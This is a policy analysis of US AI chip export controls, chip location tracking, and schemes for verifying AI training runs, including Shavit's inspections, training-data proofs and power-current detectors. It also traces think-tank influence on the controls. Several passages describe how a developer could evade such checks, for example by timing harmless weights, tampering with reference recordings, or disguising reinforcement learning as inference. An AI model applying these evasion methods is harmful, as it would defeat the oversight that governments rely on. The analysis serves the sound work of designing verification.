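Some buyers may prefer an untracked Chinese chip to a tracked American one. Beijing has an interest in encouraging suspicion of American chips, and in July it denounced the three bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Chinese companies largely stopped buying the H20 after the regulator's questions, but officials were discouraging purchases anyway, so it's hard to say how much the alleged backdoors mattered.

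Buyers outside China have few alternatives for now because Huawei has put its overseas sales on hold. That could change if China solves its memory shortage.

Supporters also think tracking would increase sales. The original *Chip Security Act* (2025) suggests that better detection of smuggling would allow more flexible export rules and larger shipments to partner countries. The November 2026 licence requirement for chips going to Malaysia and four other countries strengthens this argument, because buyers there may be unable to get chips without tracking. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American server company with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that the firm would adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to do so helped customers get approval.

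On 30 November, Nvidia also announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, but it gave no start date. Three days later, Jensen Huang, its newly reinstated chief executive, conceded before the Senate that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026).

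The requirement depends on Nvidia's power to refuse future sales, so it should work best on companies that want to keep buying. A front company that disappears after one shipment doesn't have that reason to keep the software running. Fleet Intelligence also gathers information for customers to show BIS in an audit, but it doesn't let BIS monitor the chips directly.

Even perfect tracking would not stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad. ChinaTalk estimated that they rented more than twice as much compute abroad as they obtained through smuggling. A chip in Malaysia passes a location check no matter who rents it.

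### A partial registry on paper

BIS has dealt with rented chips through paperwork instead. To decide whether a data centre abroad needs a licence under the November rules, somebody has to find out how much compute it provides to Chinese companies. Licence applications for the five countries with a high risk of diversion also show BIS who is buying chips and where they are supposed to go.

Nvidia collects some of the same information. Before allocating chips, it now asks neoclouds to list their customers and how much capacity each needs, according to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026), which summarises a report by The Information. Nvidia also checks some chips at customers' sites after delivery.

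Together, these records cover much of what Khan wanted in 2021. They are weakest after the first sale, because no general rule requires later owners to report transfers, and they contain little information about chips that left the factory before the rules existed.

Huizenga's text would let the Commerce Department fill much of that gap. The department could record the location and current user of every covered chip abroad, and demand this information from anyone who designs, sells or ships one, but it wouldn't have to keep such a record. Rehman wants the record to be compulsory, partly because it could later help governments verify compliance with an international treaty on AI. It would be far from complete for that purpose, because the requirements don't apply to chips inside the United States.

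## Can anyone verify what a training run did?

Even with a complete chip registry, a government would know only where the chips are, not what they have computed. Developers report the computation, as they did under the 2023 US executive order and do now under the EU's AI Act. A regulator can't calculate total training FLOP from a finished model, because the weights show the number of parameters but not the number of training tokens.

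A regulator can fine a company that lies, but rival governments that agreed to limit training would have much less recourse against each other. Each would gain by cheating while the other kept its promise, so each would want evidence that the other could not easily fake. In *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), UN advisers made the general point that self-reporting is no substitute for outside checks.

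### Shavit's inspection scheme

Five months after the first US chip controls, Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out a way for inspectors to get such evidence. (Chinchilla is a language model from DeepMind.) The scheme has five steps:

1. At random moments, a chip's firmware briefly pauses it and copies the model weights in its memory. The owner stores the copy. The firmware records a hash, a short fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone altered the copy.
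2. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, with the data in order, the settings and regular checkpoints, which are saved versions of the whole model.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random from a list of who owns them. They check each chip's serial number, look for tampering and read its hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer produces the matching transcript. Inspectors rerun a few short stretches of the training to see whether they lead to roughly the same weights.
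5. If the transcript is genuine, inspectors compare it with the rule, such as a limit on total compute.

If the weights were copied on a fixed schedule, a developer could load harmless ones just before each copy. A chip usually holds only a slice of a large model, but that slice contains millions of numbers. Shavit thinks a developer would find it very hard to invent an innocent training history that produces the same numbers, so one incriminating chip would be enough to expose a violation.

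### How many chips would inspectors have to check?

Suppose 1 percent of a company's chips took part in a forbidden training run. If inspectors check 300 chips at random, the chance that they miss all the misused ones is:

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

If a company used 1 percent of its chips for a run, inspectors who checked about 300 chips at random would find at least one of those used about 95 percent of the time, whether the company owned 30,000 chips or 3 million. But for OpenAI at the end of 2025, 1 percent would have been equivalent to 17,000 H100s, slightly more than Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. To catch a run on 0.1 percent of the chips with the same probability, inspectors would have to check about 3,000.

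The calculation holds only under certain conditions:

- **Inspectors know where all the chips are.** If a company trains on chips that are missing from the list, inspectors can check every chip on it and find nothing.
- The choice is random, and the owner can't swap or wipe chips before inspectors arrive.
- Every misused chip carries evidence. In Shavit's example, a chip saves a copy once every ten days on average, so after 30 days of training there is a 95 percent chance that it has saved at least one.
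- Inspectors can recognise a forged transcript.

The first condition is the hardest to meet. Epoch AI's central estimate is that the equivalent of 660,000 H100s have been smuggled into China, 40 times the size of the cluster that trained Llama 3.1 405B. Many older chips lack the security features that the scheme requires. Some AI chips run climate models and other scientific programs, which firmware can't easily tell apart from training. Shavit therefore expected that owners would have to exempt some chips from monitoring at first.

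Shavit estimated that inspectors would need to make about 232,000 checks a year to have a 90 percent chance of catching a 10^25 FLOP training run anywhere in the world within 30 days of its end. If each inspector made 1,000 checks a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The estimate assumes a world chip stock equivalent to about 30 million H100s, which the real stock has probably passed this year. It also covers only runs that reach twice the legal limit, because a copy of the model saved before a run crosses the limit is not evidence of a violation.

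Efficiency gains would increase the number of checks needed, because smaller forbidden runs take more checks to catch. If the compute needed for a dangerous capability halves every eight months, the number of checks must double at the same rate. After 27 months, Shavit's 232 inspectors would have to become more than 2,300.

### Testing the transcript

Inspectors can't rerun every training run in full, since that would take as much compute as the original runs. A few months after Shavit's paper, *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) looked for ways to catch a false transcript with less compute. It defined a proof of training data as any procedure that lets a developer convince an outsider of which data produced a given set of weights.

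The main new test in "Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data" uses the fact that a model predicts text unusually well just after training on it. The effect is strongest at the next saved checkpoint and then fades. Inspectors can sample the text that the developer lists for one stretch of training, and measure how much more the model's predictions of it improved over that stretch than its predictions of text it never saw.

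For example, inspectors find the level of improvement that 10 percent of the unseen text falls below. If the developer trained on all the listed text, very little of it should fall below that level. If the developer skipped half of it, the skipped half should behave like unseen text, and 10 percent of that half, or at least 5 percent of all the listed text, should fall below the level.

This test catches data that the developer listed but didn't use. Inspectors still have to rerun parts of the training to find data that the developer used but didn't list. Choi and colleagues would also make the developer commit to the order of the data and the random starting weights in advance. Otherwise a dishonest developer could claim to have started from weights that were already close to the finished model.

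In experiments on small language models, these tests caught every known attack on an earlier version of the problem and added as little as 1.3 percent to the compute of the original run. But they have no mathematical guarantee, and they would almost certainly miss a change to a handful of documents. They are therefore better suited to enforcing a rule about total compute than a ban on training on particular dangerous texts.

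### Methods that need no new chips

Recent chips can sign a statement about the software they are running. But according to *AViD Workshop 2026*, the secure modes that make this useful are typically impractical for the largest models and require trust in the chip's manufacturer. The Chinese government has accused Nvidia of hiding backdoors in its chips, so researchers have been looking for evidence that inspectors can collect from outside the chip.

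One source of evidence is the current a chip draws, which follows a different pattern when the chip trains a model than when it answers users (inference). Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. Kimpson then fitted a detector only to recordings of permitted work, so that it would flag anything unfamiliar. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. On a separate test day, it caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among ordinary inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

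In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) had found no published false-alarm rates for this kind of monitoring, so even a figure for one chip is progress. But at that rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Kimpson's model was also tiny, with 168 million parameters, and the experiment did not include a developer who adjusts the disguise to fool the detector.

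Inspectors would make the reference recordings on the developer's own chips, which gives a dishonest developer another way to cheat. When Kimpson inserted 90 seconds of training into 28 minutes of the permitted work used to set the alarm level, the detector missed one form of hidden training entirely and gave no sign that anything was wrong.

Inspectors could also monitor the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device that would hash everything entering or leaving. Inspectors could later pick hashes at random, and the developer would have to produce the matching data and show that its declared work accounts for it. Simple optical splitters would let each side see what the other's equipment sends, so neither would need to trust the other's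 processors.

The device would make it hard to send a secretly trained model out through the cables, but it would not prevent the training run itself. Guards would still have to stop people from carrying the model out on a drive. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

Two companies have begun trials on real hardware. Amodo, an engineering firm, reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that it is building a pilot on a rack of H200s. The pilot combines taps on the network cables with recomputation, which means repeating some of the declared work to see whether the results match. Lucid Computing, a start-up, is testing several methods on H100 servers at a government-funded research institute. Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* explains that the institute's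 team plans the attacks without showing them to Lucid beforehand, and that the results will be published even if the methods fail. Both trials are far smaller than the clusters that train frontier models.

### Scattered runs and reinforcement learning

Random inspections can still work when a training run is spread over several sites, as long as every chip is on the inspectors' list. Distributed training does make it dangerous to exempt small clusters. Inspectors would like to ignore these clusters because they can't train a large model alone, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that better methods of distributed training may let developers combine them.

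*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of superhuman AI. It covers every cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s. At the speed Meta achieved, 16 H100s would need about 50 years to perform 10^25 FLOP, but 50 such clusters working together could do it in about a year.

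Reinforcement learning is harder to verify. The model spends much of its time generating attempts at a problem, which is inference, and updates its weights afterwards. Kimpson counted a window as training only if it contained a complete weight update, so a data centre that generated attempts and sent them elsewhere for the updates might look like an ordinary chatbot service. A developer also can't commit to the training data in advance, because the data don't exist until the model produces them. Shavit left that problem open.

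The draft treaty would set a separate compute limit for training that follows the main run, and would restrict larger runs to approved methods, including approved reinforcement-learning algorithms. Inspectors would then need to know which algorithm a developer was using as well as how much compute.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) instead proposes auditing how a company divides its compute. In its example, research on new capabilities takes 66 percent of a company's compute without a slowdown and 20 percent with one. The company would log every job, including internal inference, so it couldn't avoid the limit by switching from training to reinforcement learning. Dean and Larsen concede that companies could cheat on the basic version of the audit, but think extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, a company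 of OpenAI's size in 2025 could still hide about 100,000 H100s, enough to perform 10^26 FLOP in a month.

### Why has no government adopted it?

No existing agreement depends on verifying training runs. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the United States proposed the system in September 2026 and kept chip controls out of the discussion. Such a system relies on each side choosing to report incidents. In November, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work. Military AI is also a bad place to start verifying agreements. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* expects severe political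 obstacles to detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons.

Governments are unlikely to sign limits that they can't check, and they have little reason to fund verification before signing. According to *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), if they agreed to pause training now, they would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites to check compliance. With better verification tools, the data centres could reopen for permitted work.

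Developers also worry about exposing their secrets. Choi and colleagues assume that the inspector can see the training data and weights, which no American company would willingly show to a Chinese official. Shavit proposes that the developer hand over only hashes at first, then run the tests in an isolated data centre that both sides trust. But that data centre would need chips that both sides trust, which are hard to get.

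In November, a group of Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), on what the two countries could realistically check.

### What the 2026 appeals ask for

Demand for these tools grew suddenly in July 2026, when employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had more than 1,200 signatures a day later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The letter asks the US government to back international work on the technology and forms of governance that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*), but it does not ask for a slowdown itself.

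The request also doesn't mention a compute limit. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean controlling when AIs above a certain capability level appear. If the request means the same thing, verifiers would need to check more than a FLOP total. IFP, a Washington think tank, responded to the letter in August by recommending that the United States use its AI talks with China to prepare verification measures.

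In September, Amodei (2026) made a more specific proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Every frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of continuing access its employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Amodei called this the key step for making any promise to slow down verifiable, and committed Anthropic to it.

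In November, Amodei (2026) said in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators, and proposed making them one of five elements of a federal law. The other four are risk assessments, testing and auditing, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole.

Embedded evaluators avoid many of the technical problems. They can ask an engineer whether a job is reinforcement learning, which is much easier than inferring it from an electric current. They work well for checking an American company under American law, provided the company doesn't hide things from them. But the Chinese government has little reason to trust their reports about Anthropic, and the US government would have as little reason to trust evaluators chosen by a Chinese company.

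Amodei wants the United States to seek international coordination on safety, though he acknowledges that verifying compliance would be difficult. He would keep the export controls in the meantime. In 2023, Shavit hoped that verification might eventually allow the United States to lift some of the controls, if the American and Chinese governments could agree on permitted uses for the chips and inspectors could confirm that Chinese companies followed the agreement.

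## Did the proposals cause these policies, and did the policies serve their aims?

Some of the people behind the early proposals later wrote the export controls, so their ideas very likely had some influence. It is harder to say how much, because the United States was already restricting Chinese technology companies when Khan and Flynn began publishing.

### From CSET to the White House

The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, traces the 2022 controls to a small group from CSET and the NSCAI who had joined Biden's staff by 2021:

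| Person | Earlier work | Posts under Biden |
|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Founding director of CSET | Led White House policy on technology and national security |
| Tarun Chhabra | CSET | Senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council (NSC) |
| Saif Khan | CSET | Director for technology and national security at the NSC, then adviser to the Commerce Secretary |
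| Ben Buchanan | CSET | Director for technology and national security at the NSC, then White House special adviser on AI |
| Chris McGuire | Research director of the NSCAI | NSC technology team |

During Biden's presidential transition, members of the group already had instructions to start work on equipment controls. They added AI chips to the plan later. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, told The Wire China that CSET and the NSCAI were the two most influential outside institutions on the subject.

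Matheny worked at the White House from March 2021 to June 2022, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). He left after Biden approved the plan in early 2022 but four months before the October rule. IFP's staff profile *Saif Khan* describes Khan as the Commerce Secretary's principal adviser on AI, so he worked in the department that issues the controls as well as in the White House.

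Parts of the October rule, including the 16/14 nm limit for logic chips, closely resemble CSET's earlier recommendations. In March 2021, Khan and two CSET colleagues also recommended restricting the components China needed to build its own lithography machines, such as light sources and optics. BIS restricted supplies to Chinese equipment makers nineteen months later.

Critics have focused on who paid for this work. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published in October 2023, reports that CSET got almost all its money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The foundation gave CSET $55 million before CSET's launch in 2019 and $42 million in 2021. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, which supports export controls. The Washington Examiner found that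 Matheny had recruited Buchanan under a law that lets the government borrow university staff. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff.

The money helps explain how a new think tank could afford to study chip factories in such detail. It is poor evidence that a donor dictated the policy, and CSET says it chooses its own research and recommendations. Khan was recommending equipment controls in 2019, before Anthropic existed. Politico's article is mainly about congressional fellows placed by the Horizon Institute. Open Philanthropy effectively created the institute in 2022, too late for its fellows to shape a plan that Biden approved early that year.

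### What was already under way

In April 2018, the Commerce Department cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from American suppliers for breaking the terms of a sanctions settlement. Trump overruled the department within weeks, during trade talks with Xi Jinping. Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act the same year, with support from both parties and largely out of concern about China (Bown 2020, *Export Controls*). The act called for controls on "emerging and foundational technologies" but left the administration to decide which technologies those were.

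The United States restricted exports to Huawei in May 2019. The first restrictions had little effect because suppliers argued that goods shipped from outside the United States weren't American exports. The Trump administration responded in 2020 with the foreign direct product rule that stopped TSMC from supplying Huawei. It also pressed the Dutch government to stop ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China. McGuire told The Wire China that the researchers had found a chokepoint in the supply chain and the Trump administration had "demonstrated we had the regulatory tools" to use it.

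Some staff also served under both presidents. Thomas Krueger handled export controls, including policy on AI and semiconductors, at the NSC from 2020 to 2022, according to Just Security's *Thomas Krueger*.

The military had its own reasons to want controls. In *Implementing the Biden Administration's China Strategy*, a Carnegie Endowment study, Chivvis (2026) reports that the Pentagon feared China's armed forces were catching up. Allen told New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) that China had bought AI chips ostensibly for commercial purposes and diverted them to uses such as modelling nuclear weapons.

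The goal also became more ambitious. *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2022), a speech given before the October rule, replaced the aim of staying a couple of generations ahead with that of keeping "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips.

Chivvis gives a technical reason for the change. A buyer can combine older chips to match the computing power of newer ones, especially if it doesn't mind the extra cost and electricity use. About three A100s equal one H100 by BIS's measure of processing performance, so a country one generation behind can make up much of the difference by buying more chips.

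Sullivan also cited that year's sanctions on Russia as proof that export controls could wear down an adversary's forces. Plans for controls on China had earlier influenced those sanctions. According to The Wire China, officials were already planning to use the foreign direct product rule against China in late 2021, when Sullivan asked why they wouldn't do the same to Russia.

The timing was partly due to chance. Nvidia was about to begin full production of the H100, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it. In August 2022, Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and China responded by firing missiles around the island. One official told Chivvis that this reaction "enabled us to pull the trigger".

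### Would the chip controls have happened anyway?

The United States would probably have restricted more Chinese companies and more chipmaking equipment no matter who worked at the NSC, because the legal authority and the hostility to China were both in place by 2020.

The 2022 decision to deny AI chips to a whole country is much harder to explain without this group. The rule came out less than two months before ChatGPT. In CFR's *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates*, the journalist Sebastian Mallaby points out that people inside the AI companies believed in scaling laws at the time, but many outsiders did not. Chivvis reports that the NSC's technology staff believed in them, partly because of informal contacts with the leading companies. The staff reasoned that if capability grew exponentially with compute, a small early restriction would have a large effect later.

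Other departments preferred looser controls. Treasury officials, including Secretary Janet Yellen, wanted to keep China dependent on American technology. They expected China to catch up eventually, and thought a ban on high-end chips would encourage it to build its own industry. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo leaned the same way. In 2023, her department proposed letting Nvidia keep selling China a chip roughly equivalent to the A800, according to one of The Wire China's sources, but the White House and three other agencies refused.

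The Treasury's argument was very close to the one Flynn had published at CSET in 2020. So former CSET staff overrode CSET's own earlier advice on chip sales. Khan, who had argued for continuing most civilian sales, helped design the controls that ended them. The early proposals influenced the equipment controls more than the chip ban, which resulted more from what their authors later came to believe about AI.

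Even this may give the group too much credit. Presidents tend to hire people who already agree with them, and Biden told his team to "go for the jugular" in technological competition with China. If he wanted broad controls from the start, he could have found other people to write them.

The most useful missing evidence is the internal strategy paper that senior officials approved in the summer of 2021. If it relied on CSET's figures and cut-offs, and papers from 2020 showed that the government had no similar plan, the case that CSET influenced the policy would be strong. If the earlier papers already contained such a plan, the CSET group would look more like people who carried it out skillfully. Testimony from Treasury officials would also be valuable, since they opposed the policy and have little reason to flatter the people who devised it.

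### Who put compute thresholds into law?

The idea of a legal duty to report large training runs developed in 2023, partly among the people who had made the early proposals, which did not include it.

In April 2023, Jeff Alstott, a researcher at RAND who had worked with Matheny in the White House, circulated a plan for licensing advanced AI. According to Politico, he said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff. In July, *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung and a large group of co-authors including Brundage, Shavit and Hooker, proposed safety standards for the most capable models, registration and reporting for their developers, and a regulator with the power to enforce the rules. It gave 10^26 FLOP as an example of a threshold, and Biden's order adopted the same number in October. Hooker argued against compute thresholds a year after the paper came out.

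The matching number is some evidence of influence, but 10^26 was also an obvious choice for anyone who wanted a round figure just above existing models. The evidence about who drafted the text is better. Matheny, who was running RAND by then, acknowledged that it had helped with the order. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), the Republican Senator Ted Cruz cites a later Politico report that RAND staff supplied "substantial" drafts, particularly for the section with the reporting duty. RAND's spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz was attacking the order as a step towards censorship, so he is not a neutral source, but RAND disputed only the extent of its role.

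After ChatGPT, Biden would very likely have issued some kind of order on AI even without the proposals. Sam Altman of OpenAI was asking Congress for a licensing regime. The order was less certain to rely on compute. The Trump administration's order of June 2026 relies on capability tests instead, so officials had other ways to choose which models to cover. The researchers therefore probably had a large influence on the form of the reporting duty, though mostly through what they did in 2023.

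Less is publicly known about who chose the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The negotiators settled on it after Biden's order, so they could have taken the idea from the order, from the same 2023 papers or from European advisers. Drafts from November 2023 would help to show which. Until those drafts are published, the EU's threshold is the weakest evidence that the early proposals influenced policy.

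### What were the controls for?

BIS justified the October rule mainly on military grounds. Some of the officials behind it have since described their motives differently.

Chhabra discussed the export controls in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, an interview recorded in September 2025, after he had joined Anthropic. He said language models had been "a big focus" in 2022, but it was easier to explain that the chips went into computers that model nuclear weapons. He added that such modelling needs too few chips for the controls to affect it much.

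In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan defends the original justification for the controls, arguing that everything in it was true and that the controls were worth having whether or not very powerful AI arrived. But the administration was also thinking about such AI. In *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming*, a 2025 conversation with the journalist Ezra Klein, Buchanan said officials were "building a foundation for something that was coming" after they left office.

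Alan Estevez, who ran BIS at the time, says in a June 2026 interview that AI will drive future military operations (The Wire China, *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*). On that view, a general-purpose language model is a military technology, and slowing Chinese AI as a whole is a military aim.

Dean Ball, a lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told The Wire China that the military rationale for the export controls was "a nice lie" and that their real aim was economic competition. He argued that if the Chinese army wants to use AI, it will find the chips regardless of what ordinary companies can buy. He is probably right about small military projects, but his argument is weaker for a frontier model, which takes far more chips than an army could easily hide or divert.

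None of these officials gave careless AI development as the main reason. Khan and Heim had both considered keeping compute from reckless developers, but the controls distinguish between developers by country. Sullivan discussed the more extreme risks on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution in August 2025. He said he took them seriously but found them "too imponderable at the moment" and preferred to work on nearer-term problems such as cyberattacks and job losses.

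The controls could still serve safety indirectly if American companies used their lead to develop AI more carefully. But a government that wants the largest possible lead will never consider any of it spare.

### Did the controls buy time and leverage?

Chhabra defends the controls by arguing that Chinese developers have talent and energy, and would be in a much closer race with the United States if they had all the chips they wanted. He expects transformative AI within about three years, and if he's right, even a temporary advantage matters a great deal. If AI develops more slowly, China has time to build the industry it lacks, and the advantage matters much less.

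He also rejects the Treasury's hope of keeping China dependent. He argues that Beijing usually buys a foreign product until Chinese companies can make it, then pushes the foreign seller out, and that after the actions against ZTE and Huawei, no Chinese leader would have trusted American suppliers anyway. CSIS's *China’s New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War* supports him on this point. It identifies April 2018, when the United States cut off ZTE, as the decisive moment for China's chip strategy, and argues that much of China's response to the October 2022 controls was under way years earlier.

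Bown warned in 2020 that the ZTE and Huawei cases might push Beijing into a more aggressive industrial policy. Steinfeld (2025), in *Chips, China, and Choke Points*, argues that American chip measures, including subsidies, are in many ways "actively counterproductive" and could badly damage the American chip industry. The timing in the CSIS account weakens this argument against the 2022 rule in particular but doesn't refute it, because the rule gave Chinese companies that were still buying Nvidia's chips a new reason to support local suppliers.

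The controls did create leverage. In May 2025, the United States restricted exports of chip-design software after China had suspended sales of some rare earths and magnets, and it lifted the restriction in July when China agreed to resume some of those sales. Officials also linked renewed sales of the H20 chip to rare earths. But these trades restored supplies that China had been selling before the dispute, and no public deal has exchanged chips for commitments on AI safety.

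Using the controls this way also weakened the US case for allied cooperation. Matt Axelrod, who led export enforcement at BIS under Biden, told The Wire China that the United States had always denied using export controls for economic leverage, which had helped it ask allies to give up sales. Kazuto Suzuki of the University of Tokyo said Japan accepted the lost profits because it could not accept a conflict with the United States. Klumpp and Hensing (2024), in *As Large of a Lead as Possible*, thought voluntary cooperation among allies would protect American security better, but did not expect it under Trump.

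Many supporters of the controls opposed trading them for any concessions. When the administration allowed H20 sales to resume, a group of security experts and former officials from Trump's first term called the decision "a strategic misstep", as Phenomenal World (2025) reports.

### Chinese retaliation

China responded with controls on materials that the rest of the world depends on it to supply:

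| Date | Chinese measure | American or allied action shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips | Dutch and Japanese equipment controls, following the American ones |
| December 2024 | Ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | Memory and equipment controls, announced a day earlier |
| April 2025 | Export licences for seven rare earths and related magnets | New tariffs on Chinese goods |
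| October 2025 | Much wider rare-earth controls, covering some goods made abroad | Entity List restrictions extended to companies at least half owned by listed ones |

The first two measures look like direct answers to the chip controls. The two that most alarmed American industry followed tariffs and a broader export rule, so they should not be blamed mainly on chip policy. But by October 2025 China was claiming authority over foreign products containing small amounts of Chinese material. This is much the same method as the foreign direct product rule, so the United States could hardly object to it in principle. A Wall Street Journal report quoted by the blog Law in Action described the October rule as a threat to the chip supply chain.

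China paused that rule at the end of the month as part of a wider truce, which did not include a US agreement to sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips. According to TBPN Digest's *Former NSC official Chris McGuire on the US-China tech freeze* (2025), McGuire thought the truce favoured Beijing, which could use the time to get around the controls and close the gap. On his account, the mineral controls had helped China gain time to catch up, which worked against the aim of the chip controls.

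### Did they make cooperation on AI harder?

Someone worried about unsafe AI might accept a smaller American lead in return for an agreement with China. The export controls could make such an agreement less likely by convincing China's leaders that the United States wants to hold their country back.

The diplomatic record is less clear. China suspended military contacts and climate talks after Pelosi's visit, two months before the October rule. Chivvis lists the rule as one of three causes of the crisis in relations that autumn, alongside the visit and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Yet Biden and Xi met in Bali five weeks after the rule and set up a channel between Sullivan and China's top diplomat, Wang Yi. The two governments later opened a dialogue on AI risk. At their meeting in Geneva in May 2024, the Chinese side protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry.

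Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Sullivan for The Cognitive Revolution, raised the critics' worry that the controls could lead China to go to war. He compared them to the United States cutting off Japan's oil in 1941, after which Japan chose to fight before its supplies ran out. Labenz also thought the purpose of the controls had grown from denying China military applications, to denying it frontier models, to limiting how many AI workers its economy could run. A Chinese citizen might reasonably see that limit as an attempt to deny people an AI doctor.

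Sullivan denied any such intention and said the controls would not have that effect. He saw no sign that Beijing felt driven to war, and noted that people who call the controls dangerously provocative often also call them useless. Those claims are in some tension, but both can be true, since a country may resent a policy it can partly evade. Sullivan also thinks China largely believes it will overcome the controls by making its own chips. If so, China has little reason to offer much in exchange for lifting them, and the controls give the United States less leverage over AI safety than their defenders hope.

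The United States and China have kept talking about AI while the controls remain. In September 2026 the United States proposed an incident alert system that left out chips, which made the proposal easier to discuss but gave China no relief from the controls in return for joining.
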